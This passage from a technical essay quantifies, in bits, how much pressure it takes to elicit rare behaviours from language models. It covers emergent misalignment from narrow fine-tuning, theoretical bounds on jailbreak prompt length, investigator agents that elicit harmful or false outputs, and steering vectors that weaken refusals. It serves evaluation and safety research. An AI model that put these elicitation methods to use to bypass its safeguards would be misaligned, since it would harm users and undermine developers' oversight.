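EDL shares a weakness with KL, because it describes a particular training run. A different learning rate or order of examples can change it, so a large EDL doesn't rule out another run producing the same behaviour with a smaller one. Its definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to reinforcement learning.

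### How few parameters are enough

Limiting how many parameters training can change also limits how much information it can supply. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports experiments that trained only a random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

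At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, so the original model must already have contained nearly everything the improved performance required.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes (208 bits), in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fixed random patterns spread these numbers across the model's weights. Training them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

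They suggest this is because a reward carries less information than a written solution, but a larger share of it is relevant. If a model writes four solutions and each is marked right or wrong, the marks supply at most 4 bits. A written solution contains far more information, but much of it is about wording, and supervised training doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest.

The jump from 76% to 91% may overstate the effect of training 13 parameters. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used a published baseline that put the same model at 88% before training, which leaves much less improvement to attribute to those parameters. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. But training 13 parameters also raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them much harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of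 the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

Limiting the number of trained parameters doesn't limit KL. Thirteen parameters can make a model always answer in another language, which would move every response far from the reference policy. A small update can also take a lot of work to find, and the right values for the 13 parameters in these experiments took three passes through thousands of problems. Once found, they are trivial to share. If a harmful disposition is as latent as these mathematical abilities, a few hundred bits could be enough to bring it out. These experiments don't test that, because they elicited useful skills rather than dispositions.

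### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest evidence about bad dispositions comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, showed that a small change to the model's weights can cause this. They trained a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest standard add-on to a model's weights, at one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Depending on the training data, the model then gave misaligned answers to between 9.5% and 21.5% of open-ended questions.

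A commenter objected that the training data consisted of bad medical, financial and sporting advice, which is much closer to the test questions than insecure code is. A larger Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. How far misalignment spreads may therefore depend on how similar the test is to the training data.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training doesn't teach only the narrow task. They tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, their written account of the work, reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

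Adding good advice on other subjects didn't stop the misalignment from spreading, even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With the bad advice diluted enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty on non-medical questions worked. It kept the model close to the original everywhere except on the target task. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty had to be strong, because a model trained with a weaker one could look narrowly misaligned but show general misalignment when its weight changes were scaled up.

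Soligo and colleagues then found that the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, with a smaller change in the parameters. They call this efficiency. The general solution was also more stable, since random noise in the parameters damaged it less. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

They suggested in the comments that a narrow model has to recognize which questions are medical, and that its rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. For example, a model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits per answer. If it gives the bad answer that probability on 95% of questions but a probability of only 0.001 on the rest, its average loss is 0.64 bits. This remains a hypothesis, and Soligo has said that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that the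 team has not tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalize.

The general solution also had about twice the KL of the narrow one, on medical questions as well as general ones. So the solution that was cheaper in parameter size was the more expensive one in KL, and training without a penalty found it anyway. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning will reach the closest policy that fits the data, or that a disposition far away in KL is hard to reach by accident. (How little it can take to tip some models into misbehaviour is a question for the section on unequal danger.)

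The training may also require little information. One commenter noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and argued that a model can absorb such an instruction more easily than a rule about when to follow it. On this view, the thousands of examples may supply only a few "bits of personality". Measuring the EDL of these training runs would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

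Other work suggests that adjusting the training schedule alone is unlikely to prevent the general solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved behaviour elsewhere without fitting the training data less well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared a KL penalty with three other defences. The best overall was mixing in general training examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. Mixing can evidently work better than it did for Soligo and colleagues if the examples are well chosen.

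Counting examples can also mislead us about how easily fine-tuning adds or removes a disposition. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

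## Prompt search: three ways to count the bits in a prompt

Prompt search changes only the model's input, and there are at least three reasonable ways to put a number of bits on it.

**Output KL** measures how much the added prompt changes the model's distribution of responses to a request, as KL(with || without). It treats the prompt like any other form of elicitation pressure.

**Prompt surprisal** is the negative log probability of the prompt under some distribution of ordinary prompts, such as a language model fitted to real conversations. It measures how unusual a prompt the evaluator needed.

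**Search count** is the logarithm of the number of prompts tried. It is like the log n of best-of-n sampling, except that n counts prompts instead of responses.

Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and finds a 20-token one that makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. The prompt's tokens have an average surprisal of 5 bits.

| Account | Calculation | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt surprisal | 20 × 5 | 100 |
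| Search count | log₂ 1,000 | 10 |
| Output KL (minimum) | log₂ 1,000,000 | 20 |

Output KL can be very large for a harmless prompt, because prompts are meant to change what the model writes. If the evaluator asks for an answer in French, nearly every token is one the model would hardly ever have written otherwise, and the KL may reach hundreds of bits. The table therefore gives only the minimum KL needed for the behaviour, as the earlier sections did for fine-tuning.

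Prompt surprisal has a different fault. It measures the improbability of one exact wording, but the amount of optimization depends on the total probability of all the prompts that would have worked. Any particular 20-token sentence has a surprisal of roughly 100 bits, even one picked at random from a chat log. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 works, then finding one that works takes about 10 bits of optimization, however improbable each working prompt is.

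The search count estimates the same 10 bits, but only if the candidates were a fair sample of ordinary prompts. If an experienced attacker wrote them, the count reveals very little about ordinary prompts. (An attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which the section on rival units measures as leaked bits per query.)

### How the three accounts constrain each other

Keeping the best of n draws can make an outcome at most n times as likely, yet in the table 1,000 tries appear to have made a behaviour a million times as likely.

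The figures differ because they use different baselines. The behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on the original request. But if one ordinary prompt in 1,000 makes it certain, its average rate across ordinary prompts is at least one in 1,000. Measured from that average, the search has raised the rate by at most 10 bits.

Prompt surprisal limits output KL in a similar way. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in ordinary use and p(y|x) the probability of response y to it. The average response distribution is

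m(y) = Σ D(x) · p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all prompts. The chosen prompt x* contributes D(x*) · p(y|x*) to this sum and no term is negative, so p(y|x*)/m(y) is at most 1/D(x*). The log ratio for every response is then at most the prompt's surprisal, and so is the KL from m. There is no such limit on the KL from the model's responses to one fixed request, which is why a short password could unlock so much in the models of *The Elicitation Game*.

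The same argument gives a bound on how rare a behaviour can be in ordinary use:

surprisal of the behaviour ≤ surprisal of the prompt + surprisal of the behaviour given that prompt

If a 100-bit prompt produces the behaviour half the time, the bound guarantees a rate of only 1 in 2¹⁰¹ on ordinary prompts, which is too low to be useful. The bound also holds for a category of prompts. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 falls in the category, and half of the responses to prompts in the category show the behaviour, the total is about 11 bits, which guarantees a rate of at least 1 in 2,000.

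Prompt optimization tends to find adversarial strings that real users are unlikely to type, which is a good reason to search for categories of queries instead. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) therefore searches for natural-language descriptions of user queries that lead a model to violate its character specification, the developer's account of how it should behave.

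### Prompts as evidence for a bad component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how long a prompt must be to bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved and α is the small weight of P₋ before any prompt. These needn't be separate parts of the network. A model learns from many kinds of text, and one can group the sources into a worse-behaved and a better-behaved set.

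A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of the ill-behaved component become

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

so each sentence that P₋ is more likely to write than P₊ is evidence for P₋. Let β be a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, in nats, when the sentences come from P₋. After k sentences the log odds have risen by at least kβ on average. The two components are about level once kβ reaches log(1/α), the surprisal of the ill-behaved one.

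The theorem makes this precise. Score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and suppose that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a sufficient length in sentences is

(1/β) · [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

With α at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and β = 5, this is (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the component another million times rarer, seven are enough.

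The mixture also accounts for the gap between 100 bits and 20 in the earlier example. Suppose ordinary prompts follow P itself, and the prompt works so well that P₋ ends up with nearly all the weight. Bayes' rule then gives P(s) ≈ α · P₋(s), and taking logs,

surprisal of the prompt ≈ log(1/α) + surprisal of the prompt under P₋

If α is one in a million, switching to the ill-behaved component takes 20 of the 100 bits. The other 80 are needed to specify any particular text of that kind.

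The theorem measures the effect of safeguards in the same units. If the developer samples n responses and shows the user only the best-behaved one, Wolf and colleagues add log n to the bracket. For 64 responses, this adds 4.2 nats, which raises the required prompt length by less than one sentence at β = 5. A protective system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's text) raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the user must write more in total than in a single prompt.

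#### What the experiments support

Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements showing an unwanted trait and used it as a stand-in for P₋, with the unmodified chat model as P₊. For one trait, each sentence carried about 20 nats of evidence. They then gave the chat model longer and longer prompts sampled from the fine-tuned copy, and its distribution converged on the copy's. Using a line fitted to the first few sentences, they estimated that the turning point would come at about three sentences, close to where the behaviour changed. A default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

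The fitted parameters are rough. Wolf and colleagues suggest that log(1/α) could be 18 to 30 nats (26 to 43 bits) and that β could be 5 to 20. But at β = 20, a turning point of three sentences would require log(1/α) to be 60 nats, twice the top of their range. The logarithmic form is more believable than any particular estimate of α.

They also found that β was about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model, and conjectured that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. If training raised log(1/α) from 10 nats to 20 and β from 1 to 5, the behaviour's surprisal would double, but the turning point would move from ten sentences to four. If the conjecture is right, a developer could make a model safer as measured in bits while shortening the prompts that break it.

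The theorem needs some strong assumptions. The prompt must keep adding evidence however long it gets, although a version with slowly decaying evidence also works. More questionably, P₋ has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and a model that has learned to refuse whenever it recognises manipulation may have no such component. The theorem also treats the prompt as text from the model's own distribution, and building the prompt requires sampling from something close to P₋. An attacker with only a chat window has to guess, but one with the weights can make an approximation of P₋ by fine-tuning, as Wolf and colleagues did.

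### Investigator agents

One can also train a model to write the prompts. In Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, an investigator model receives a desired response y and writes a prompt x intended to make a target model produce it. With π for the investigator and p for the target, training maximizes the average of

log p(y|x) − β₁ · log π(x|y) + β₂ · log p(x)

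Here log p(y|x) rewards prompts that make the output y more likely. The β₁ term rewards the investigator for spreading its probability over many prompts. The β₂ term penalizes the prompt's surprisal under the target, which favours natural language. Without this penalty, searches often end in gibberish that is easy to detect and block.

If both weights are 1, the objective rearranges to

log p(y) − KL( π(x|y) || p(x|y) )

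where p(y) is the probability of the response averaged over prompts drawn from p(x), and p(x|y) is the distribution of prompts that would have preceded it. The best possible investigator samples from p(x|y), and its score is exactly minus the surprisal of y. So the KL of its prompts from ordinary ones, plus the average surprisal of the response given the prompt, adds up to the surprisal of the response in ordinary use. The variety term is what makes this work. It refunds the cost of picking one particular wording, like the 80 bits in the mixture example.

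Li and colleagues first trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response, using ordinary prompts and the target's responses to them. They then refined it with direct preference optimization on pairs of prompts, training it to favor the prompt more likely to elicit the response. In some of these runs, the investigator collapsed into asking the target to repeat the desired text. To get more variety, they trained further investigators with a penalty on prompts that earlier ones would have written.

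The repetition trick is a good test of the three ways to count bits. It reveals almost nothing about what the model is inclined to say, yet its output KL is as large as that of any other successful prompt. The trick does show up in prompt surprisal, which is high because the prompt has to contain the improbable text.

For behaviours that no single string can define, Li and colleagues replaced the exact match with a written rubric and a judge model. Their investigators succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B on a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. They also induced false statements 85% of the time.

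The search count is nearly meaningless for a trained investigator, because the investigator does most of its searching during training. If its first prompt for a new behaviour works, the count is log 1 = 0 bits. An evaluator who reports that figure should also report how much training the investigator received.

### The propensity bound

When every response fails, all of an investigator's prompts receive the same reward, so it learns little. Transluce, the non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, addressed this in 2025 with the propensity bound (PRBO). 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

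Fix a prompt, and let p be the target's distribution over responses. Let S(y) be a score for how well response y shows the behaviour, and let q be a helper distribution that shows it more readily, for example the same model with its refusals weakened. The quantity to bound is the log of the average of e^S under the target. Since the target almost never shows the behaviour, we rewrite this as an average over the helper's responses:

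log E_p[ e^S ] = log E_q[ e^S · p/q ]

E_p and E_q are averages over responses from p and q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log E_p[ e^S ] ≥ E_q[ S + log p − log q ] = E_q[ S ] − KL(q || p)

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. An evaluator can estimate it without seeing the target misbehave. To do so, the evaluator samples responses from the helper, scores each one and computes each response's probability under both models. The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p · e^S, which has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum in reinforcement learning.

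To read this as a price, let S be 0 for responses that show the behaviour and hugely negative for the rest. The left side is then the log of the behaviour's probability. If the helper always shows the behaviour, its average score is 0 and the bound becomes

probability of the behaviour ≥ e^(−KL(q || p))

This uses the inequality from the first section to put a lower bound on the rate. If a helper is 13.8 nats from the target on a prompt, the rate on that prompt is at least one in a million.

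The bound is tight only if the helper changes the model's output no more than the behaviour requires. If the true rate is one in a million but the helper also writes in a slightly different style, which adds 5 nats, the guaranteed rate falls to about 1 in 150 million. A low bound may therefore mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the helper makes unnecessary changes, so a developer can't cite it as evidence of safety.

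Graded scores complicate the price. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, state the formula, each sampled response earns

λ · S + log p − log q

where λ sets how many nats one point of score is worth. Suppose scores run from −100 to 0 and λ is 1. A response 10 points short of full marks then counts the same as a perfect response that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times rarer. A PRBO figure for a graded behaviour means little unless λ and the scoring rubric come with it.

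Burzyński and colleagues also give a later variant that draws one response from the helper and one from the target itself. The target's response needs no correction, so its value is λ · S. The reward is the larger of the two responses' values, minus log 2 (1 bit). Subtracting log 2 keeps the average a valid lower bound, because max(a, b) − log 2 is never more than log[(e^a + e^b)/2]. The variant lets the investigator use the helper while successes are rare and the target's own responses once successes are common.

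#### What Transluce found

Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families. According to 3Blue1Brown, the agents found previously unknown behaviours in these models, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger catalogue, with over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour and more than 175,000 transcripts from six newer open-weight models. Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as answering an English question in Russian, and others are dangerous. One of its search methods evolves prompts towards a behaviour, and another generates and tests prompts in bulk.

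They then estimated how often each behaviour occurs by resampling responses to the prompts they had found. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses, which leaves 6.6 bits of surprisal, and others appear almost every time, which leaves near zero. Nearly all the pressure had gone into finding the prompts. Like these estimates, the propensity bound counts only the bits for the behaviour given the prompt and omits those used to find the prompt. A full total would add the KL divergence of the investigator's prompts from ordinary ones.

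The searches also exploited flaws in the scoring. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and Chowdhury and colleagues had to revise their rubrics over several rounds of human review. This is overoptimization again, with a rubric as the proxy, and such errors make it seem that eliciting a behaviour takes fewer bits than it does.

Another 2026 auditing method, *BLOOM-WILT*, reports the strength of a behaviour alongside the probability that the unmodified model gives to the elicited response. It mixes the model's usual next-token probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to misbehave, and revises the auditor's messages between attempts. On one harmful behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average strength was 100%, compared with 51% for best-of-n sampling. The typical token probability under the unmodified model was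 also higher, at 40% compared with 27.5%, so the surprisal per token was about 1.3 bits instead of 1.9.

That suggests the text is realistic, but it doesn't show how many bits it takes to elicit the behaviour. The mixing favours tokens that are likely under both distributions, so it tends to produce high-probability text in any case. The method also bars tokens below a minimum probability, which limits the surprisal of each token but not of the whole response. With a minimum of 1%, twenty tokens at that minimum could still add up to about 130 bits.

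### From tested prompts to deployment

A developer usually wants to know what will happen over billions of ordinary queries, few of which resemble an investigator's best prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) predicts the risk at deployment scale from the largest elicitation probabilities seen in a much smaller test. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to it.

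Most queries contribute almost nothing to the risk, so the average over a small test can be badly misleading. The highest failure probabilities in the test show how quickly worse queries turn up as the sample grows. Suppose no test response fails, and the surprisal of a failure is 20 bits for the most dangerous of 100 queries and 14 bits for the most dangerous of 10,000. The surprisal falls by 3 bits with each tenfold increase in queries. If that continues, it will be 8 bits for the most dangerous of a million queries, a failure rate of 1 in 256.

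This plot of the forecast relates two of the three ways to count bits, with the search count on one axis and the surprisal that remains after the search on the other. The line can't stay straight forever, because surprisal can't be negative and in this example the line would reach zero bits at about 460 million queries. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed shape of the tail, and on deployment queries resembling the test queries. An attacker who chooses queries deliberately can move along the curve much faster than ordinary users.

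An evaluator can also search for dangerous inputs and then correct for how unusual they are. This method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures and weights each one by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compared it on small transformers with extrapolation from the model's internal activations, and importance sampling performed best. The weights play the role of prompt surprisal, but they are averaged over many inputs, so no single string has to account for the full 100 bits. The correction requires a formal distribution of inputs, which real users don't supply.

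*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a 2026 post, estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. It mixes the model with an unsafe version, measures the failure rate where failures are common, and extrapolates back to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed about a thirtieth as many samples as plain sampling. The extrapolation relies on the log of the failure rate changing linearly with the strength of the mixture. The post describes this pattern as empirical and warns that it may not hold elsewhere.

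A commenter described one way the extrapolation could fail. Suppose the behaviour is insulting the user, and the unsafe model favours a different insult from the original model. Mixing in more of the unsafe model makes its insult more common but leaves the original's unchanged, so the extrapolation tracks the wrong insult and can greatly underestimate the overall rate. The propensity bound would also be low with this unsafe model, but it is only meant to be a lower bound. The commenter proposed capping the max-divergence between the mixed model and the original, so that no output could become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under the original.

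## Activation steering: from vector length to bits

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering adds another list of the same size, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the vector is no longer added.

Many steering vectors are the difference between two averages. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, records the activations at the last token of each text, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) does this with 50 problems, each with a wordy solution and a terse one. Adding the vector shortened a model's written reasoning by up to 67% without reducing its accuracy.

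Researchers must also choose the vector's strength, the number that multiplies it. They usually try a range of strengths and keep the one whose outputs human or model judges score highest, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026).

Strength times length would measure pressure if equally long vectors pushed equally hard, but they don't. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steered a 1.2-billion-parameter model just before its output layer, with a separate vector at each token position. They optimized these vectors for a reward in several ways, then measured their combined length and the KL:

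| How the vectors were chosen | Combined length | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on length | 48 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on estimated KL | 340 | 47.5 |
| Direct KL penalty | 459 | 120 |
| No penalty | 475 | 162 |
| AISP, an earlier method | 2,632 | 304 |

AISP's vectors were 5.5 times as long as the unpenalized ones but had less than twice the KL. (These KLs come from responses written by the unsteered model, so they are not quite the whole-response KL, which requires responses from the steered one.)

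Best-of-256 sampling on the same prompts has a KL of at most 4.5 nats, about a tenth of the KL for the vectors with a penalty on estimated KL. Those vectors led to a higher reward, 9.60 against 8.89, but we can't use these figures to calculate the reward gained per nat, because the reward is for the best response found during the whole search, while the KL is for the final steered policy.

### Why doubling the strength quadruples the KL

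The output layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose we add a vector just before this layer, and at strength 1 it raises the score of token x by δ(x). At strength m, the new distribution is

steered(x) = reference(x) · e^(m·δ(x)) / Z(m)

where Z(m) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the average log ratio gives

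KL(steered || reference) = m · (average of δ under the steered policy) − log Z(m)

The derivative of log Z(m) is also the average of δ under the steered policy. When we differentiate the whole expression, the two averages cancel and leave

rate of change of KL = m · (variance of δ under the steered policy)

For small m, this variance is close to V, its value under the reference policy. The KL is therefore about ½ · m² · V nats, so doubling m roughly quadruples the KL.

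V is the Fisher information in the direction of the vector, a measure of how strongly the output distribution responds to it. A vector that raises every token's score equally has a V of zero and doesn't change the distribution, however long it is.

Most steering happens at earlier layers, so the change passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, worked out the sensitivity for this case. If J is the matrix that describes how a small change at the steered layer alters the final activations, and H is the Fisher information at the output, then adding a vector v at strength m gives

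KL ≈ ½ · m² · vᵀ(JᵀHJ)v

The matrix JᵀHJ varies by layer and input. In GPT-2 Small, the most sensitive direction was typically 50 to 95 million times as sensitive as the least sensitive one, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, nearly all the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of three to six directions out of 4,096, although Wang and colleagues had to approximate the matrix for these larger models.

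They also used the formula to find the direction that achieves a given change with the least KL. They tested this by changing a verb's form, for example from "run" to "runs", while disturbing the probabilities of unrelated words as little as possible. For the same change in verb form, ordinary difference-in-means vectors typically caused 1.4 times as much KL among unrelated words as this direction did on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times on Llama and 1.8 times on Qwen.

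### Where the quadratic formula fails

Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time, its first token decides whether it complies, and steering raises the score of the complying token by m. Then V is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and we can compare the formula with the exact KL:

| Strength m | Compliance | Quadratic formula (bits) | Exact KL (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.007 | 0.014 |
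| 2 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.46 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 100% | 7.3 | 6.6 |

The formula underestimates the KL by a factor of two when compliance has risen to only 2.7%. As compliance becomes more common, the variance of δ increases, so the KL grows faster than the square of the strength. Once compliance is nearly certain, the variance falls to zero and the KL levels off at 6.6 bits, the behaviour's surprisal, while the formula's estimate keeps growing.

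The formula is least accurate for rare behaviours and large changes, which are what elicitation usually aims for. Wang and colleagues calculated how short a vector must be for the formula to be guaranteed accurate. In a synthetic model, the vectors they needed were typically 82 to 1,183 times that limit, depending on the model's size. The guarantee is cautious, so exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the formula was badly wrong. The direction the formula recommended was still almost identical to the true best one.

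A developer who only wants a small push can set a KL budget first and calculate the steering strength from it. Azizi and colleagues allowed 0.001 nats per token, which adds up to at most 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. They calculated the largest safe strength from a bound with quadratic, cubic and quartic terms, which also covers the curvature of the later layers. They limited KL(reference || steered), which is nearly equal to KL(steered || reference) for small pushes but penalizes rare new outputs much less. They also estimated the model's sensitivity from the median of 50 examples, so individual tokens can exceed the budget.

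For larger pushes, an evaluator should measure the KL directly, which is always possible because anyone who can steer a model has its weights.

### An exchange rate between examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, have come closest to an exchange rate between prompting and steering. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering shifts its prior odds. The two add up:

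log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the log-odds with neither, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the effect of the examples. A positive α makes each further example count for less. (Wolf and colleagues' mixture theory of prompts uses the same arithmetic, but without a term for steering.)

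The main experiments used five personas that models rarely adopt: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues asked the model whether it would say a certain statement, and for half the questions the answer that fitted the persona was "no". The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered in character. They combined these prompts with difference-in-means vectors at various strengths and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

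They fitted the four constants separately for each model and dataset, then tested the equation on steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 on a different task, where Llama-3.1-8B had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Many of the probabilities were close to 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A harder test is to predict how many examples it takes for the persona's answer to become the more likely one. The correlation on that test was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

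To find this switching point, set the log-odds to zero:

N = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with log-odds in nats. Without steering, the persona starts at a probability of 0.25% and takes 36 examples to reach 50%. One unit of steering reduces this to 16 examples, and two units reduce it to 4. The first unit therefore replaces 20 examples and the second replaces 12.

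The equation also predicts sudden switches. With 16 examples in the prompt, the same model shows the persona 12% of the time without steering, 50% with one unit and 88% with two. The log-odds rise steadily, but the probability changes fastest near 50%. A developer who tests a model slightly below the switching point might rarely see a behaviour that a few more examples would make common.

The constants hold only for the vector, model and dataset they came from. In each of the three smaller models, steering worked best at one layer and had no clear effect at most others. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. The equation also describes averages over 100 random prompts, and individual inputs can respond differently. Hsu and colleagues found that a fixed strength steers some inputs too much and others too little, and that calculating the strength from the model's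 current activations worked better on nearly every combination of model and task they tried.

The equation breaks down if the push is too strong. When it was, the persona's answers fell back to 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, even after many examples. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw a similar reversal in free text in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They built vectors from the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model. As they increased the steering strength, the share of coherent harmful answers rose, then fell as the text degenerated. Evaluators should therefore try a range of strengths and report the lowest KL at which the behaviour reaches the chosen frequency.

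### Bits of log-odds are not bits of KL

Log-odds can also be stated in bits, which invites confusion with KL. Taking a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% multiplies its odds by 999, a shift of 10.0 bits, but the minimum KL for the same change is 4.0 bits. The gap depends on the final frequency:

| Frequency after starting at 0.1% | Shift in log-odds (bits) | Minimum KL (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.02 |
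| 50% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 99.9999% | 29.9 | 10.0 |

KL is an average over the steered model's outputs, so a large shift in the odds of a behaviour adds little KL while the behaviour is still rare. A further shift also adds little once the behaviour is nearly certain, because it affects only the few responses that don't yet show it. The minimum KL can't exceed the behaviour's surprisal under the original model, even though the log-odds can rise without limit.

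The same amount of steering can therefore produce very different amounts of KL. In the invented example above, one unit always adds 2 nats (2.9 bits) of log-odds. With no examples in the prompt, it raises the persona's probability from 0.25% to 1.8%, which requires at least 0.03 bits of KL. With 25 examples, it raises the probability from 27% to 73%, which requires at least 0.67 bits. Both figures are measured from the unsteered model with the same prompt.

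Log-odds are convenient for measuring the combined effect of successive stages of elicitation, because the shifts add up, unlike KLs. But they describe only the chosen behaviour, so a vector that also ruins the model's grammar can produce the same shift as one that changes nothing else. Converting a shift into a minimum KL also requires the behaviour's starting frequency.

### Most of the change comes in the first few tokens

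In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) measured where in a response steering changes a model's predictions. They built one vector to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. They built another to make models more compliant, using harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying openings. They then gave the original and steered versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B the same prewritten responses and calculated the KL divergence at each token.

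In both models the KL was largest in the first few tokens, especially for responses to harmful requests, and quickly fell to a steady level. Xiong and colleagues suggest the opening matters so much because it determines whether the model refuses, and the rest of the response tends to follow from it. Since neither model wrote the harmful responses, the figures show where the steered model differs but can't be summed to get its KL over a whole response.

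Both vectors weakened refusals. When the researchers sent harmful requests directly, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B. That change requires an average KL of at least 1.2 bits per response. The JSON vector raised the share from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B, although it came from formatting instructions unrelated to safety.

### How steering differs from prompting inside the model

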